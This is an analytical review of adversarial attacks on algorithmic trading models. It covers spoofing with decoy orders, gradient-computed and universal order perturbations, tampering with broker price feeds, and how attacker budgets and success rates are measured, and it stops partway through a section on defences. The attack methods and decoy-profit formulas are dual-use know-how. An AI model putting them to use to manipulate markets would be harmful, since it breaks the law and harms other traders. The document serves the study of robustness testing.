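# Adversarial attacks on trading models as a test of robustness for deployed decision systems

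## Trading models, adversarial inputs and attacker budgets

Algorithmic trading uses computer programs to decide what to buy and sell in a financial market, when, and at what price. Many of these programs contain a statistical model that predicts price movements from recent market data, and some also process news. An adversarial attack on such a model is a small change to its input that an attacker chooses to make the model give a wrong output or one the attacker wants.

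Research on adversarial attacks began with spam filters in the early 2000s and after 2013 turned mostly to image classifiers, where the imagined attacker can alter every pixel at no cost. An attacker in a market faces more limits. To change the market data, they must place orders backed by money, tamper with a data feed or plant a false news story. The victim keeps its model secret, the attacker usually wants a profit, and exchanges and regulators watch for manipulation. People who try to get a stolen card past a fraud detector, or malicious software past a filter, work under limits that look similar. Anyone who runs an automated decision system can therefore ask whether the attacker models from trading research are a sound basis for testing fraud detectors, credit models, malware filters and language-model agents (language models that act through software tools), and where they fail to apply.

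### One decision, from data to order

A program that trades Ford shares for a fund might receive a stream of prices and orders from an exchange and headlines from a news service. The alpha model, the part of the system that predicts price movements, turns these into a forecast, such as a rise of a fifth of a cent in the next ten seconds. *What Is the Typical Structure of a Quantitative Trading System?* describes a standard layout in which the alpha model, a risk model and a transaction cost model all feed a portfolio construction model, which sets how much of each share the fund should hold. An execution model then works out the orders. If trading costs half a cent a share, a forecast gain of a fifth of a cent leads to no order.

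The decision pipeline is the chain from data source through model to action, including the rules, checks and people along the way. For high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2021) divides the pipeline into only two parts, price prediction and execution logic. Execution logic is a firm's own set of buy and sell rules, which account for costs, delays, regulation and the sequence in which the exchange fills orders.

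Their attacks target only the price prediction, and a wrong forecast does not always lead to a wrong trade. The execution rules may absorb the error, as in the Ford example, or enlarge it. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *When AI Meets Wall Street* that small deviations can spread and persist in heavily automated financial systems because later steps reuse a model's outputs as inputs. An experiment that measures only the forecast cannot show whether the error is absorbed or enlarged.

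Accounts of how widely advanced models are used in trading differ in tone. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), from a standards body for financial markets, describes machine learning as long established in finance and more advanced AI as "relatively nascent". In the same month, ESMA (2026), the European Union's markets regulator, referred to the "extended use" of AI in algorithmic trading. Trading firms rarely publish their models, so researchers attack stand-ins. Goldblum and colleagues chose simple models as a testbed and did not try to match what firms use.

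### The order book and spoofing

An order book is an exchange's list of unfilled buy and sell orders, by price and size. A very small one for Ford might look like this:

| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $9.03 | 500 |
| Sell | $9.02 | 300 |
| Buy | $9.01 | 400 |
| Buy | $9.00 | 600 |

The lowest selling price is a cent above the highest buying price, so nobody trades until someone accepts the other side's price. A buyer who wants 300 shares immediately pays $9.02 a share, which uses up the sell orders at that price and makes $9.03 the lowest selling price. When several orders wait at one price, most exchanges fill the earliest first, a rule that *Limit Order Books* (2010) describes as by far the most common. Traders can also withdraw an order any time before it executes, as *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) explains.

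Because traders can withdraw their orders, distorting the book can be cheap. The exchange sends the book to everyone, including trading programs, and a new order appears in it almost immediately. The models that Goldblum and colleagues attacked receive the book as an average of the prices on both sides, weighted by the number of shares at each price. For the four lines above, the average is $9.0139. If someone adds an order to buy 1,000 shares at $9.00, a human reader would probably take it as a sign of demand and expect a higher price, but the average drops to $9.0089 because the new shares are at the bottom of the book. A model's prediction from that drop depends on the patterns in its training data.

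Spoofing is placing orders one intends to cancel, to give a false picture of supply or demand. A spoofer who wants to buy cheaply places large sell orders, buys when other traders lower their prices, and then cancels the sell orders. The US Congress outlawed spoofing in futures and related markets in 2010, defining it as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before ...".

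Whether an order counts as spoofing depends on the trader's intent. In guidance from 2013, the CFTC, the US futures regulator, said that cancelling an order in good faith is legitimate and that recklessness alone does not make a trader liable. It also said that a single instance can break the law and that a partly filled order can still be a spoof. The anti-spoofing provision covers trading venues registered with the CFTC. For shares such as Ford's, US authorities rely on more general laws against manipulation.

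Goldblum and colleagues describe spoofers' orders as naive, hand-crafted adversarial perturbations. The comparison is fair for the orders' effect on a model, but it doesn't settle whether adversarial orders are legally spoofing. Orders computed to mislead a model are spoofing only if the trader intends to cancel them.

### The perturbation and the set of allowed changes

Let f be a model, x an input and y the output that the attacker wants. An adversarial perturbation is a change d, from a set S of allowed changes, such that

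f(x + d) = y.

This is the targeted form. In the untargeted form, the attacker accepts any incorrect output. In Goldblum and colleagues' experiments, x is one minute of order book data, made up of 6,000 snapshots taken a hundredth of a second apart. The output is a forecast of up, down, or little change over the next ten seconds.

The definition needs S because an attacker who may replace the whole input can obtain almost any output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest d, measured by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, for which f(x + d) = y and every pixel kept a legal value. On images of handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, reduced the accuracy of the networks they were computed for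 to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly, so resistance to noise is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker.

Later image research mostly fixes the limit in advance by letting S contain every d whose norm, a measure of size, is at most some small number ε. ‖d‖∞ is the largest change to any single entry, ‖d‖₂ is the length just described, and ‖d‖₀ is the number of entries that change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* why ε is small. A slight change should leave the true class of the input as it was, so a different answer from the model is an error. This reasoning is less secure in a market, because an order is a real offer to trade and may move the price that the model is forecasting.

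A limit in money produces a different set. Write a for the attacker's list of orders, with aⱼ shares at price pⱼ. The capital required is

C(a) = Σ pⱼaⱼ,

and the attacker must keep C(a) at or below a budget c, which Goldblum and colleagues set at $100,000. The attacker picks a, and the market's rules turn a into d. An order that nobody fills stays in the book, so one order placed at the start of the minute can alter thousands of later snapshots while tying up capital once. ‖d‖₀ would count every one of those altered entries. The attacker can also add only whole shares, and cannot remove other people's orders.

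A norm bound and a dollar budget limit an attacker differently. The experiments allow orders at the ten best prices on each side, so a norm bound of 1,000 shares per entry would let the attacker add 20,000 shares to a snapshot. At the prices of autumn 2019, when the data were recorded, those shares would have been worth about $180,000 for Ford, at $9 each, or $3.6 million for the chipmaker Nvidia, at $180 each. A budget of $100,000 covers roughly 11,000 Ford shares or 555 Nvidia shares, and the attacker may place them all at one price.

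A money limit also changes how attackers search for d. Attackers usually follow the model's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's error fastest. The standard image attack starts from a random point inside the norm limit and moves back to a permitted point whenever a step leads outside. Goldblum and colleagues found no natural equivalent of either operation for a money limit. Their attack stops when the forecast changes or the budget runs out.

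The capital needed to place the attack orders is also different from the cost of the attack. Most of the orders do not execute within the minute, and the attacker lost less than a dollar on average in these experiments, before fees. Whether the attacker gains anything has to be calculated separately.

Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend them as a useful exercise, arguing that a model that fails under a norm limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. That inference looks weaker for trading models than for image models. A trading model could be fragile to tiny continuous changes in the average price that an attacker who has to buy whole shares at $180 might be unable to produce.

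### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows, can change and can spend. Carlini and colleagues divide it into goals, knowledge and capabilities. For trading, it helps to split capabilities further, because an attack can be easy in one respect and prohibitive in another.

| Part | What it fixes | A trading example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The output or outcome the attacker wants | A forecast of "down" |
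| Knowledge | What the attacker knows of the model, its data and its defences | Past order books, but not the victim's model |
| Permitted changes | Which inputs the attacker can alter, and how | New orders, in whole shares, near the best price |
| Queries | How many inputs the attacker can send to the target and observe the response | None |
| Money | Capital tied up, and losses the attacker can bear | At most $100,000 in orders |
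| Detection | How conspicuous the attack may be | Orders that are a small share of the book |

The attacker budget is the limit on an attack, which can be measured by the size of the change, money spent, number of queries, time taken or risk of detection.

Researchers tend to assume that attackers have large budgets. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and compared their answers with the assumptions behind six well-studied attacks. All six had some application in practice, but the academic versions were often too generous to the attacker, for example in allowing unrealistic numbers of queries. Companies generally either let outsiders query a model and observe its outputs or give them no access. Trading firms are in the second group. Grosse and colleagues also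 recommend including cost in threat models, since attackers act only when the benefit exceeds the expense.

An attacker's budget needs a separate entry for detection because a small change can still be conspicuous. In *USA v. Michael Coscia*, a US appeal ruling on a convicted spoofer, Judge Ripple (2017) reports that an exchange official at trial divided the average size of the orders a trader displays by the average size of those that fill. Coscia's ratio was about 1,600%, against 91% to 264% for other traders, a pattern that no norm on the model's input captures.

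Attackers are also classified by what they know. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals; NIST (2025), the US standards agency, extends the term to full knowledge of the system, including its training data. Testers assume this much knowledge because they want to find the worst case and because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret leaks. A black-box attacker doesn't know the internals and may only be able to query the model. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a "no-box" category for attackers with neither knowledge nor direct access, which is close to the position of an outsider attacking a trading firm.

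Such an outsider can try a transfer attack, which is computed on a substitute model and used on another. Szegedy and colleagues tested this with six digit classifiers. Images altered to defeat one classifier caused error rates of 2% to 87% on the others. A universal perturbation is a single change, computed in advance, that misleads a model on many inputs not yet seen. Traders would need one because they must place an attack's first orders before the rest of the minute has happened. Goldblum and colleagues say that their white-box attacks, which use the whole minute at once, pose no real security threat. Their more realistic version is a transfer attack that uses a universal perturbation.

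### What could carry over

A threat model or finding from trading carries over if it also holds for another kind of decision system. Three different claims are easy to confuse here.

The most modest one concerns the form of the threat model, which consists of a list of parts, including money and detection, and a set S of actions an attacker can really take. A bank could adopt this form for its fraud detector, replacing orders with card purchases. Zeng and colleagues give a reason to do so, finding that general surveys of attacks leave out market-mediated inputs and limits on what an attacker can afford. Adopting the form would show the bank what to test, but it wouldn't provide evidence of how well the detector will perform.

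A ranking of trading models or defences by how well they withstand attack may not hold for the bank's own candidates, because the order can change with the type of attack. Goldblum and colleagues compared a linear model, a simple neural network and an LSTM, a network designed for sequences. The LSTM lost the least accuracy to attacks that used its own gradient, but was the easiest to mislead with universal perturbations computed on the other two models. The researchers suspect that the LSTM's gradient merely hid its weakness. Anyone reporting a ranking therefore has to name the attack used, and the bank would need grounds for thinking that its own attackers would use a similar one.

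Measured numbers, such as an attack success rate or the capital an attack needs, are the hardest results to justify borrowing from other studies. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates across threat models or attacker goals. Studies also differ in what they count as a success, since an attack success rate is the share of attempts that change the decision in the way the study requires. For their universal attacks, Goldblum and colleagues start with inputs that the model classified correctly and that lie outside the target class, then count how many receive the target label. A study that counted any wrong label, or only completed trades, would report a different figure for the same attack.

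Results can differ between stocks even when the threat model and counting rule stay the same. Gradient attacks limited to $100,000 badly damaged forecasts for Ford but had little effect on those for Nvidia. Goldblum and colleagues attribute the difference to Nvidia's higher share price and thinner trading, which meant that each whole share moved the average in steps too coarse for the attack to use.

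## Attacks made by placing orders in the market

Anyone who can trade on an exchange can place orders that change the data received by trading models connected to it. Goldblum and colleagues tested how far an attacker could mislead a model this way. Their results depend heavily on how they built the models, how they simulated the orders and what they counted as the attacker's budget.

### The models and the simulated book

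They used Nasdaq order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia. For each stock they took a month of data, trained on the first 16 trading days and tested on the last four, using only the first hour of each day, when trading is busiest. They reduced each snapshot of the book to its size-weighted average price,

SWA = Σ pᵢsᵢ / Σ sᵢ,

where sᵢ is the number of shares waiting at price pᵢ and the sums run over the ten best prices on each side.

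If an order book has bids for 1,000 shares at $9.99 and 1,000 at $9.98, and offers of 1,000 at $10.00 and 1,000 at $10.01, the average price weighted by order size is $9.995. An attacker's order to sell another 500 shares at $10.01 raises this indicator to about $9.9967, just as an extra buy order lowered it in the Ford example.

Other common indicators move the opposite way. *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (Tao, Day et al., 2020) uses the imbalance, the buyers' share of all the volume in the book, with a weight for each price. With equal weights, the 500 extra shares in the example lower the imbalance from 0.5 to 0.44. An attacker who doesn't know which indicator a firm uses therefore can't be sure whether an order will raise or lower the model's input.

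For each stock, Goldblum and colleagues trained a linear model, a network with four hidden layers, and an LSTM. The models were right 34% to 37% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing among the three possible forecasts. That is a small advantage, but the researchers note that profitable price models typically beat simple baselines by only a few percentage points.

Newer forecasting models score higher on other data. In tests reported in *StochLOB* (2026), DeepLOB, a well-known neural network for order books, was right 51% to 63% of the time. Logistic regression beat it in one set of those tests, so simplicity alone is not a reason to dismiss the 2021 models.

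The researchers wrote a simulation that adds the attacker's orders to the recorded book to work out what a model would receive during an attack. An added order stays in every later snapshot that includes its price until any trade takes place at that price, and then the simulation treats the whole order as filled. In the example, a purchase of 100 shares at $10.01 would remove all 500 of the attacker's shares, even though on a real exchange 1,000 other shares would be ahead of them in the queue. This rule fills the attacker's orders too readily, so they leave the book too early. The simulated attacker also never cancels an order during the minute, and the recorded traders don't react to the new orders.

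### Searching for orders, and measuring their size

Let a be the attacker's list of orders, P(a) the change to the book once the simulation has carried those orders forward, and t the correct forecast. The attacker solves

maximise L( f( SWA( x + P(a) ) ), t ) subject to C(a) ≤ $100,000.

L is the model's training loss, which grows as the model gives less probability to t. The researchers made the simulation differentiable, so they can calculate how a slightly larger order at any moment would change L. They then enlarge the orders that help the attack most and repeat the process up to 200 times.

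The calculation produces fractions of a share, but orders on the exchange must be for whole shares, so the researchers round any fraction of about a twentieth or more up to one share. This rounding has little effect when shares are cheap and the book is full. In the example, one extra share at $10.01 moves the average by less than four millionths of a dollar. In a book with a tenth as many shares, the same order would move the average ten times as far, and at Nvidia's price each rounded-up share would also use about $180 of the budget.

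Goldblum and colleagues measure the size of an attack in three ways, which can give widely different results, as they do for the 500 shares in the example.

| Measure | Definition | The 500 shares offered at $10.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital required | Total value of all the orders placed | $5,005 |
| Relative size | The attacker's shares as a percentage of the shares in the book | 12.5% |
| Cost | Fall in the value of the attacker's cash and shares over the minute, before fees | Nothing if nobody buys; $5 if someone buys all 500 and the price ends at $10.02 |

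The cost can also be negative. If someone buys the attacker's 500 shares and the price ends at $10.00, the attacker gains $5. Prices rose about as often as they fell, so such gains offset losses in the average cost of less than a dollar. The average therefore doesn't show how much an attacker could lose in a bad minute. It also leaves out anything that happens after the minute ends, when many of the attacker's orders are still waiting in the book.

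### What the attacks did to the forecasts

The table gives accuracy without an attack, the change in percentage points after random orders and after computed ones, and the average capital used in the successful computed attacks.

| Stock and model | Accuracy | Random orders | Computed orders | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, linear | 34.66% | −0.27 | −18.00 | $26,808 |
| Ford, multilayer | 36.56% | −3.44 | −29.34 | $24,055 |
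| Ford, LSTM | 36.40% | −0.86 | −14.64 | $10,340 |
| General Electric, linear | 36.41% | −1.38 | −16.88 | $34,513 |
| General Electric, multilayer | 36.87% | −3.22 | −27.00 | $23,853 |
| General Electric, LSTM | 35.65% | −2.64 | −15.06 | $12,580 |
| Nvidia, linear | 34.15% | +3.32 | −5.17 | $53,805 |
| Nvidia, multilayer | 35.69% | −1.30 | −8.09 | $49,556 |
| Nvidia, LSTM | 37.11% | −1.23 | −1.55 | $5,327 |

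The accuracy of the multilayer network for Ford fell by 29.34 percentage points, to 7%. Orders worth about $24,000 on average overturned four in five of its correct forecasts. On Ford and General Electric, the successful attacks amounted to less than 1% of the shares in the book. A model that barely beats chance probably often gives all three outcomes similar probabilities, so a small change in its input may be enough to change its forecast. More confident models might be harder to mislead, but this experiment can't show whether they are.

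Random orders had much less effect, although each random attack had a budget of more than $2 million. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the models are robust to noise but not to cleverly placed orders. The comparison shows that most of the damage comes from how the orders are calculated, not from the size of the budget. But a three-point loss matters a great deal to a model that is only three points better than chance. Random orders reduced the accuracy of the multilayer network for Ford to 33.1%, which is no better than guessing, so a firm that relied on it would have lost its whole advantage to noise.

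A firm might respond by adding random disturbances to its training data. *StochLOB* trains a forecaster this way, using occasional large shocks, but acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee protection against real shocks to the order book, which push in particular directions and affect several prices together. A deliberate attacker's orders share both features.

Goldblum and colleagues say they could barely impair the models for Nvidia, but this overstates the models' robustness. The linear and multilayer models fell to 29% and 28% accuracy, no better than chance, and only the LSTM kept an advantage. The resistance may also come from the search method, because rounding to whole shares moves the attack away from the direction given by the gradient. An attacker who searched directly among whole numbers of shares might do better, but they did not test this.

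The capital column covers only the attacks that succeeded, so it can make a resistant model look cheap to attack. The lowest figure, $5,327, is for the Nvidia LSTM, which was the hardest model to mislead. Presumably the few attacks that worked were on inputs where almost any change would have misled the model.

All the computed attacks in the table are white-box attacks that require the attacker to know the whole minute of trading in advance. The attacker also has to know the correct forecast, since the aim is to move the model away from it. Someone who knew whether the price was about to rise or fall could trade on it and would have little reason to attack the model.

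### Attacks computed in advance

To make an attack that a trader could carry out, Goldblum and colleagues computed universal perturbations from the training days and applied them to the test days. The attacker chooses a target forecast, such as "down", and looks for one sequence of orders that pushes the model's forecasts for many different minutes towards it. The sequence specifies each order's distance from the best price, so it can be used at any price. The researchers replaced the $100,000 limit with a penalty for relative size, and they report no capital figure for these attacks.

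They computed two sequences for Ford, one on the linear model and one on the multilayer network, and tried each on all three models. The table shows how often the target forecast replaced a correct one.

| Model attacked | Sequence from the linear model | Sequence from the multilayer network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Multilayer | 23.75% | 36.1% |
| LSTM | 31.21% | 40.46% |

Four of the six cells are for transfer attacks, in which the orders were computed using a different model from the one attacked. The sequence of orders computed using the multilayer network worked better on the LSTM than on the network itself, with orders amounting to 0.8% of the shares in the book.

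The success rate counts only inputs that the model classified correctly and that lie outside the target class. When accuracy is near 36% and correct forecasts are spread evenly over the three classes, about 24% of inputs qualify, so a success rate of 40% means that the attack turned a correct forecast into the target forecast for roughly one input in ten. The attack may have produced the target forecast more often than that, because the success rate leaves out forecasts that were already wrong, and an attacker who wants "down" doesn't care whether the original forecast was right.

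The size penalty made the attack less conspicuous but somewhat less successful. In one illustration, a sequence computed without the penalty succeeded on 157 of 341 eligible inputs and made up 3.8% of the book. A sequence computed with the penalty succeeded on 123 and made up 0.9%.

The sequences are regular enough for a person to interpret. Their orders alternate between sides of the book, creating peaks and dips in the average. The paper in one place explains a sequence meant to produce a "down" forecast as an imitation of downward momentum, but elsewhere says that the models predict that peaks and dips will reverse. The second explanation fits the arithmetic better. The sequence ends with sell orders, which raise the average, so a model that forecasts a fall is predicting a reversal.

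These attacks need no knowledge of the future or of the victim's internals, but the experiment assumed that the substitute and the victim used the same stock, input and one-minute window, and that each sequence of orders started exactly when the window did. A working system that updates its forecast many times a second would receive the sequence at every possible position in its window, and the experiment does not show whether the orders would still work.

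### Tiny orders at empty prices

*Towards Robust Representations of Limit Orders Books for Deep Learning Models* (Wu, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2021) found that an order's value can be a very poor predictor of its effect on a model. Order-book models commonly receive a list of prices, ranked from best to worst, with the size available at each. If nobody is offering shares at $10.03, the list skips that price. If someone then offers one share at $10.03, that adds an entry, moves every later entry down by one and pushes the last one off the list.

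In their example, four one-share orders changed the entries of such a list by a total of nearly 400. The same orders changed the entries by a total of 4 in a format with a fixed place for every possible price, including the empty ones.

Wu and colleagues tested this on ten days of data for five stocks on the Helsinki exchange, filling the gaps in the order book with orders of the smallest permitted size. All the orders were behind the best prices, so they didn't change the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer, on which the correct forecasts were based. DeepLOB's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 51.35% according to the results table, though the lower figure is 47.5% in the paper's text. The accuracy of an LSTM that received the ranked list fell from 70.7% to 57.8%. When the same type of LSTM received the cumulative number of shares at each fixed price instead, it scored 77.5% with or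 without the extra orders.

The attacker only had to place orders that filled the gaps, without computing them from the model's gradient or knowing what would happen later in the day. A simple change to the input format removed the weakness and made the forecasts more accurate.

The attackers in Goldblum and colleagues' experiment could not have exploited this weakness, because they could add shares only at prices already in the book. The average used in the experiment covers the ten best prices on each side, so a single share placed in a gap between them would push the tenth price, and all the shares waiting there, out of the calculation. With price steps of one cent, gaps are more likely in a stock that trades at $180 than in one that trades at $9. The Nvidia models could therefore have appeared strong partly because of this rule and partly because attackers could add only whole shares.

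### What a decoy is expected to cost

An attacker recovers most of the capital behind an attack by cancelling the orders. An attacker deciding whether to go ahead would therefore care more about the expected loss and gain than about the capital required.

One alternative is to compare the attacker's spending with the victim's. Ataiefard and Hemmati (2023), in *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents*, trained an adversary that could affect its victims only by trading alongside them in a simulated market whose prices respond to orders. They gave it a fixed starting budget and rewarded it both for preserving its own assets and for changing the victim's decisions. They report that it consumed 427.77%, 187.16% and 66.97% less than its three victims. Spending can't be more than 100% lower, so the percentages must be relative to the adversary's own spending,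 which means the victims used about 5.3, 2.9 and 1.7 times as much. The adversary therefore didn't need to be richer than its victims, though the comparison doesn't show whether attacking them was worth the money.

For that, the calculation has to include a genuine order, the one the attacker wants to fill. Tao and colleagues give a small example. A buyer wants two shares, and the book offers one at $10 and one at $11, so buying now costs $21. If the buyer waits, all prices will move up or down by a dollar, and the two shares will cost $23 or $19. With u as the probability of a rise, the expected cost of waiting is

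19 + 4u.

Suppose that the buyer also places a decoy, a sell order for one share that they intend to cancel. Other traders see more supply, and the probability of a rise drops to u′. But there is a probability q that someone buys the decoy share, and in this example the attacker then has to buy it back for a dollar more than they received. The expected cost becomes

19 + 4u′ + q.

Placing the decoy is more profitable than waiting if 4(u − u′) is greater than q, where u and u′ are the probabilities of a rise without and with the decoy, and q is the probability that the decoy is filled. A decoy that lowers the probability of a rise from 50% to 45% saves 20 cents on average, so it is worthwhile only if its chance of being filled is below 20%. The comparison doesn't include the capital tied up in the decoy.

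Tao and colleagues extend the calculation to a full order book. Spoofing is more likely to pay when the genuine order is large compared with the book, when prices respond strongly to the imbalance and when the decoy is unlikely to trade. Orders further from the best price are safer for the attacker, and in the 2017 Toronto stock data used to set the model's parameters, they generally also had more influence than orders at the best price. The model covers a single decision by a single spoofer, and the other traders in it never suspect that an order might be a decoy.

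A spoofer can profit even when other traders fill its decoy orders. In *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order Driven Markets*, Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang model an investor who has five minutes to sell 9,000 Intel shares and places decoy buy orders at the best price. When the model used parameters estimated from Nasdaq data and had no penalty for spoofing, other traders filled decoys for 2,700 shares on average. The investor still earned about $3,600 more than without spoofing, partly by reselling those shares at a profit. When the model included a large enough expected fine, the best strategy was not to spoof.

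By their figures, a more traditional decoy can require much more capital. They call the book buy-heavy when the volume at the best buying price is more than twice the volume at the best selling price. To turn a typical sell-heavy Intel book into a buy-heavy one, the investor would need decoy orders for about 10,154 shares. At roughly $40 a share, that is about $400,000, or 17 times the average capital used to attack the multilayer network for Ford.

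Attackers also differ in their willingness to be left holding shares they didn't want, which a budget in dollars of capital doesn't measure. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, by Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, the trader is a market maker, who earns money by continually offering to buy and sell. The more willing market makers are to risk holding shares, the more often a learning algorithm trading for them finds strategies that involve spoofing.

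The models described so far assume a simple rule for how prices respond to a decoy. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, estimate the response from data on individual orders at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. Their network takes in recent orders, including their size and distance from the best price, and gives a probability for each possible movement of the midpoint price. Large sell orders lower its predicted price, which is the effect a spoofer who wants to buy is trying to produce.

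They then treat an order as a possible decoy and calculate what a spoofer with a genuine order of $100 could expect to gain from it. In simplified form,

expected gain = B − qL,

where B is the expected improvement on the genuine order, q is the probability that the decoy is filled and L is the expected loss if it is.

Suppose that a spoofer ties up $20,000 in a decoy, which improves the expected price of the genuine order by 0.05%. If the decoy were filled, the spoofer would lose 0.1% of its value, so L is $20. On a genuine order of $100, B is 5 cents, and the decoy is profitable only if q, the probability that it is filled, is below 0.25%. On a genuine order of $10,000, B is $5, and the same decoy is profitable for any q below 25%.

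Fabre and Challet applied their calculation to orders from 2024 and found that 31% of large orders, and 7% of all orders, could have served as profitable decoys. An honest trader can place the same order as a spoofer, so these percentages don't measure how much spoofing took place. They also assume a genuine order of $100, and would probably be higher for a larger one. The network was trained on data from 2022, so the calculation assumes that prices in 2024 would respond to a decoy as they had responded to ordinary orders in 2022.

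The attacker in Goldblum and colleagues' experiment has no genuine order that could benefit from the attack, so they measured no profit. Their cost figure still allows a rough estimate of the price improvement an attacker would need. For someone buying 1,000 Ford shares, a price better by a tenth of a cent per share would save a dollar, which is more than the attack cost on average before fees. To produce that improvement, the wrong forecast would have to make the victim trade, and the victim's trades would have to move the price. The experiment used recorded prices, so neither could happen.

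## Altered data feeds, and what the attacker can know or query

An attacker who alters a data feed changes only what one victim or one broker's customers see, while an attacker who places an order changes the market for everyone. If a share trades at $141.00 and the victim's feed shows $141.04, everyone else still sees $141.00, and the victim's own orders still fill at the real price.

An attacker who alters a data feed avoids most of the limits on order-based attacks. The attacker needs no capital, can lower a price as easily as raise it, and runs no risk that someone will fill a decoy order. The usual argument that a small perturbation leaves the correct answer unchanged is also stronger than it is for orders. A false price in the victim's feed doesn't move the market price, so the correct forecast stays the same, at least until the victim trades on the error. However, the attacker has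 to gain and keep control of the feed, and the victim can check the data against other sources because share prices are public and other companies sell them.

### A perturbation computed in advance

*Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2021) studies a program that receives prices from a broker every minute and predicts whether a share will rise or fall over the next five minutes. It considers three attackers: a hacker who intercepts the data on its way to one customer, a dishonest broker who alters the data it sends out, and a hacker who breaks into an honest broker's systems and alters the data there. The first attacker reaches one trading program, while the other two can reach every program that uses the broker.

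None of the three can compute a change for the current prices before those prices move. They also don't know which way the price is about to go, and a change that turns "fall" into "rise" in one case might do the reverse in another. Nehemya and colleagues therefore compute a universal perturbation from past data, using equal numbers of rises and falls.

Let X be a set of past price windows, f the model, y the target forecast and v the perturbation. The success rate is

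R(v) = share of windows x in X for which f(x + v) = y,

and the attacker wants R(v) to reach at least δ while the length ‖v‖₂ stays at or below ε. The algorithm starts with v = 0 and divides X into batches. If v doesn't yet produce the target forecast often enough in a batch, a gradient search looks for the smallest further change that would. The algorithm adds this change to v and, if the result is longer than ε, shrinks it back to that length. After a pass through all the batches, it stops if R(v) has reached δ and otherwise starts another pass. If a fixed number of passes isn't enough, the attacker has to accept a lower success rate or a larger perturbation.

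The data were one-minute records for S&P 500 companies from September 2017 to February 2018. Each window covered 25 minutes of prices and trading volume, which the program condensed into 17 features, such as recent returns, volatility and trends. Nehemya and colleagues trained three neural networks on data up to 1 January: one with dense layers, one with a convolutional layer and one with LSTM layers. They computed the perturbations using only 120 windows from the next three trading days and tested them on the following six weeks. Each week's test set had 100 windows before a price rise and 100 before a fall.

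The models were right 65.6% to 68.3% of the time on the test data, compared with 50% for guessing. Goldblum and colleagues say profitable models typically beat guessing by only a few percentage points, so these networks may be poor stand-ins for the ones firms use.

### What the 92% success rate measures

The attack always aimed for a forecast of "rise". In a white-box test on five stocks, the models gave that forecast for more than 92% of windows on average. With balanced test data, they would have given it for roughly 50% of windows without any attack.

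A second test covered five stocks in each of three price ranges.

| Average share price | Average change | "Rise" forecasts under attack | Forecasts the attack changed | Forecasts random noise changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,100 | $0.266 | 91.35% | 41.41% | 15.64% |
| $545 | $0.152 | 89.55% | 39.58% | 15.96% |
| $141 | $0.036 | 93.93% | 43.93% | 18.08% |

The last two columns must show the share of forecasts that changed, although Nehemya and colleagues define them as the share of windows that the model misclassified. The models misclassify about a third of windows without any noise, so the 16% to 18% reported with noise can't be misclassification rates. Subtracting the share of changed forecasts from the share of "rise" forecasts leaves almost exactly 50% in every row, which suggests that nearly all the changes went from "fall" to "rise". Out of every 50 "fall" forecasts, the attack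 changed about 40 for the medium-priced stocks and 44 for the cheapest.

Random noise of the same size changed about one forecast in six. The changes went in both directions and largely cancelled out, so the share of "rise" forecasts moved by no more than two percentage points on average. Nehemya and colleagues conclude that noise doesn't affect the models, but the changes would still matter to a firm that trades on each forecast. The comparison supports the claim that a computed perturbation lets the attacker choose the direction of the error, but it also shows that the models were fragile even without an attack.

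The perturbations were about 0.02% to 0.03% of the share price. For a $141 share, this is 3.6 cents, and a change of that size can remain after rounding to whole cents. For a $9 share, such as Ford in Goldblum and colleagues' data, 0.02% is less than a fifth of a cent. The attacker would have to send a price that exchanges don't normally quote, or change the price by a full cent, about 0.11%. Nehemya and colleagues found the cheapest group of shares the easiest to attack and suggest testing shares below $100, where rounding could reverse that trend.

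Nehemya and colleagues then dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the model. Perturbations computed on one of the three networks produced the target forecast on the other two in 94% to 95% of windows for IBM and 93% to 95% for Apple, about as often as in the white-box test. But all three networks had the same training data and the same 17 features, and the researchers attribute the result to the shared preprocessing. These transfer attacks show that hiding a network's architecture gives little protection. Keeping the choice of features private might protect a firm more, but the experiment didn't vary the features. The result applies most directly to traders who use the same open-source program.

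The success rate was highest in the first test week and generally declined as market conditions moved away from those of early January. The exception was the fifth week, which included several sharp market falls and had a lower rate than the sixth. A perturbation computed in a calm market was less able to make the models predict a rise that week. An attacker could compute a new perturbation every week but would not know in advance when the old one was about to stop working.

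Timing within the window is a problem here too, as it was for Goldblum and colleagues' sequences of orders. A program that makes a forecast every minute uses overlapping windows, so the last price in one window is second to last in the next, where v requires a different change. To keep v aligned, the attacker would have to revise prices the victim has already received, and the victim could notice this by keeping a copy. Without those revisions, v fits only one forecast in 25.

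### Detectors, retraining and a second feed

Nehemya and colleagues tested two kinds of defence and gave the defender unrealistic advantages in both. They assumed that the defender knew the perturbation, the data used to compute it and how often the attacker applied it, and that the attacker didn't adapt.

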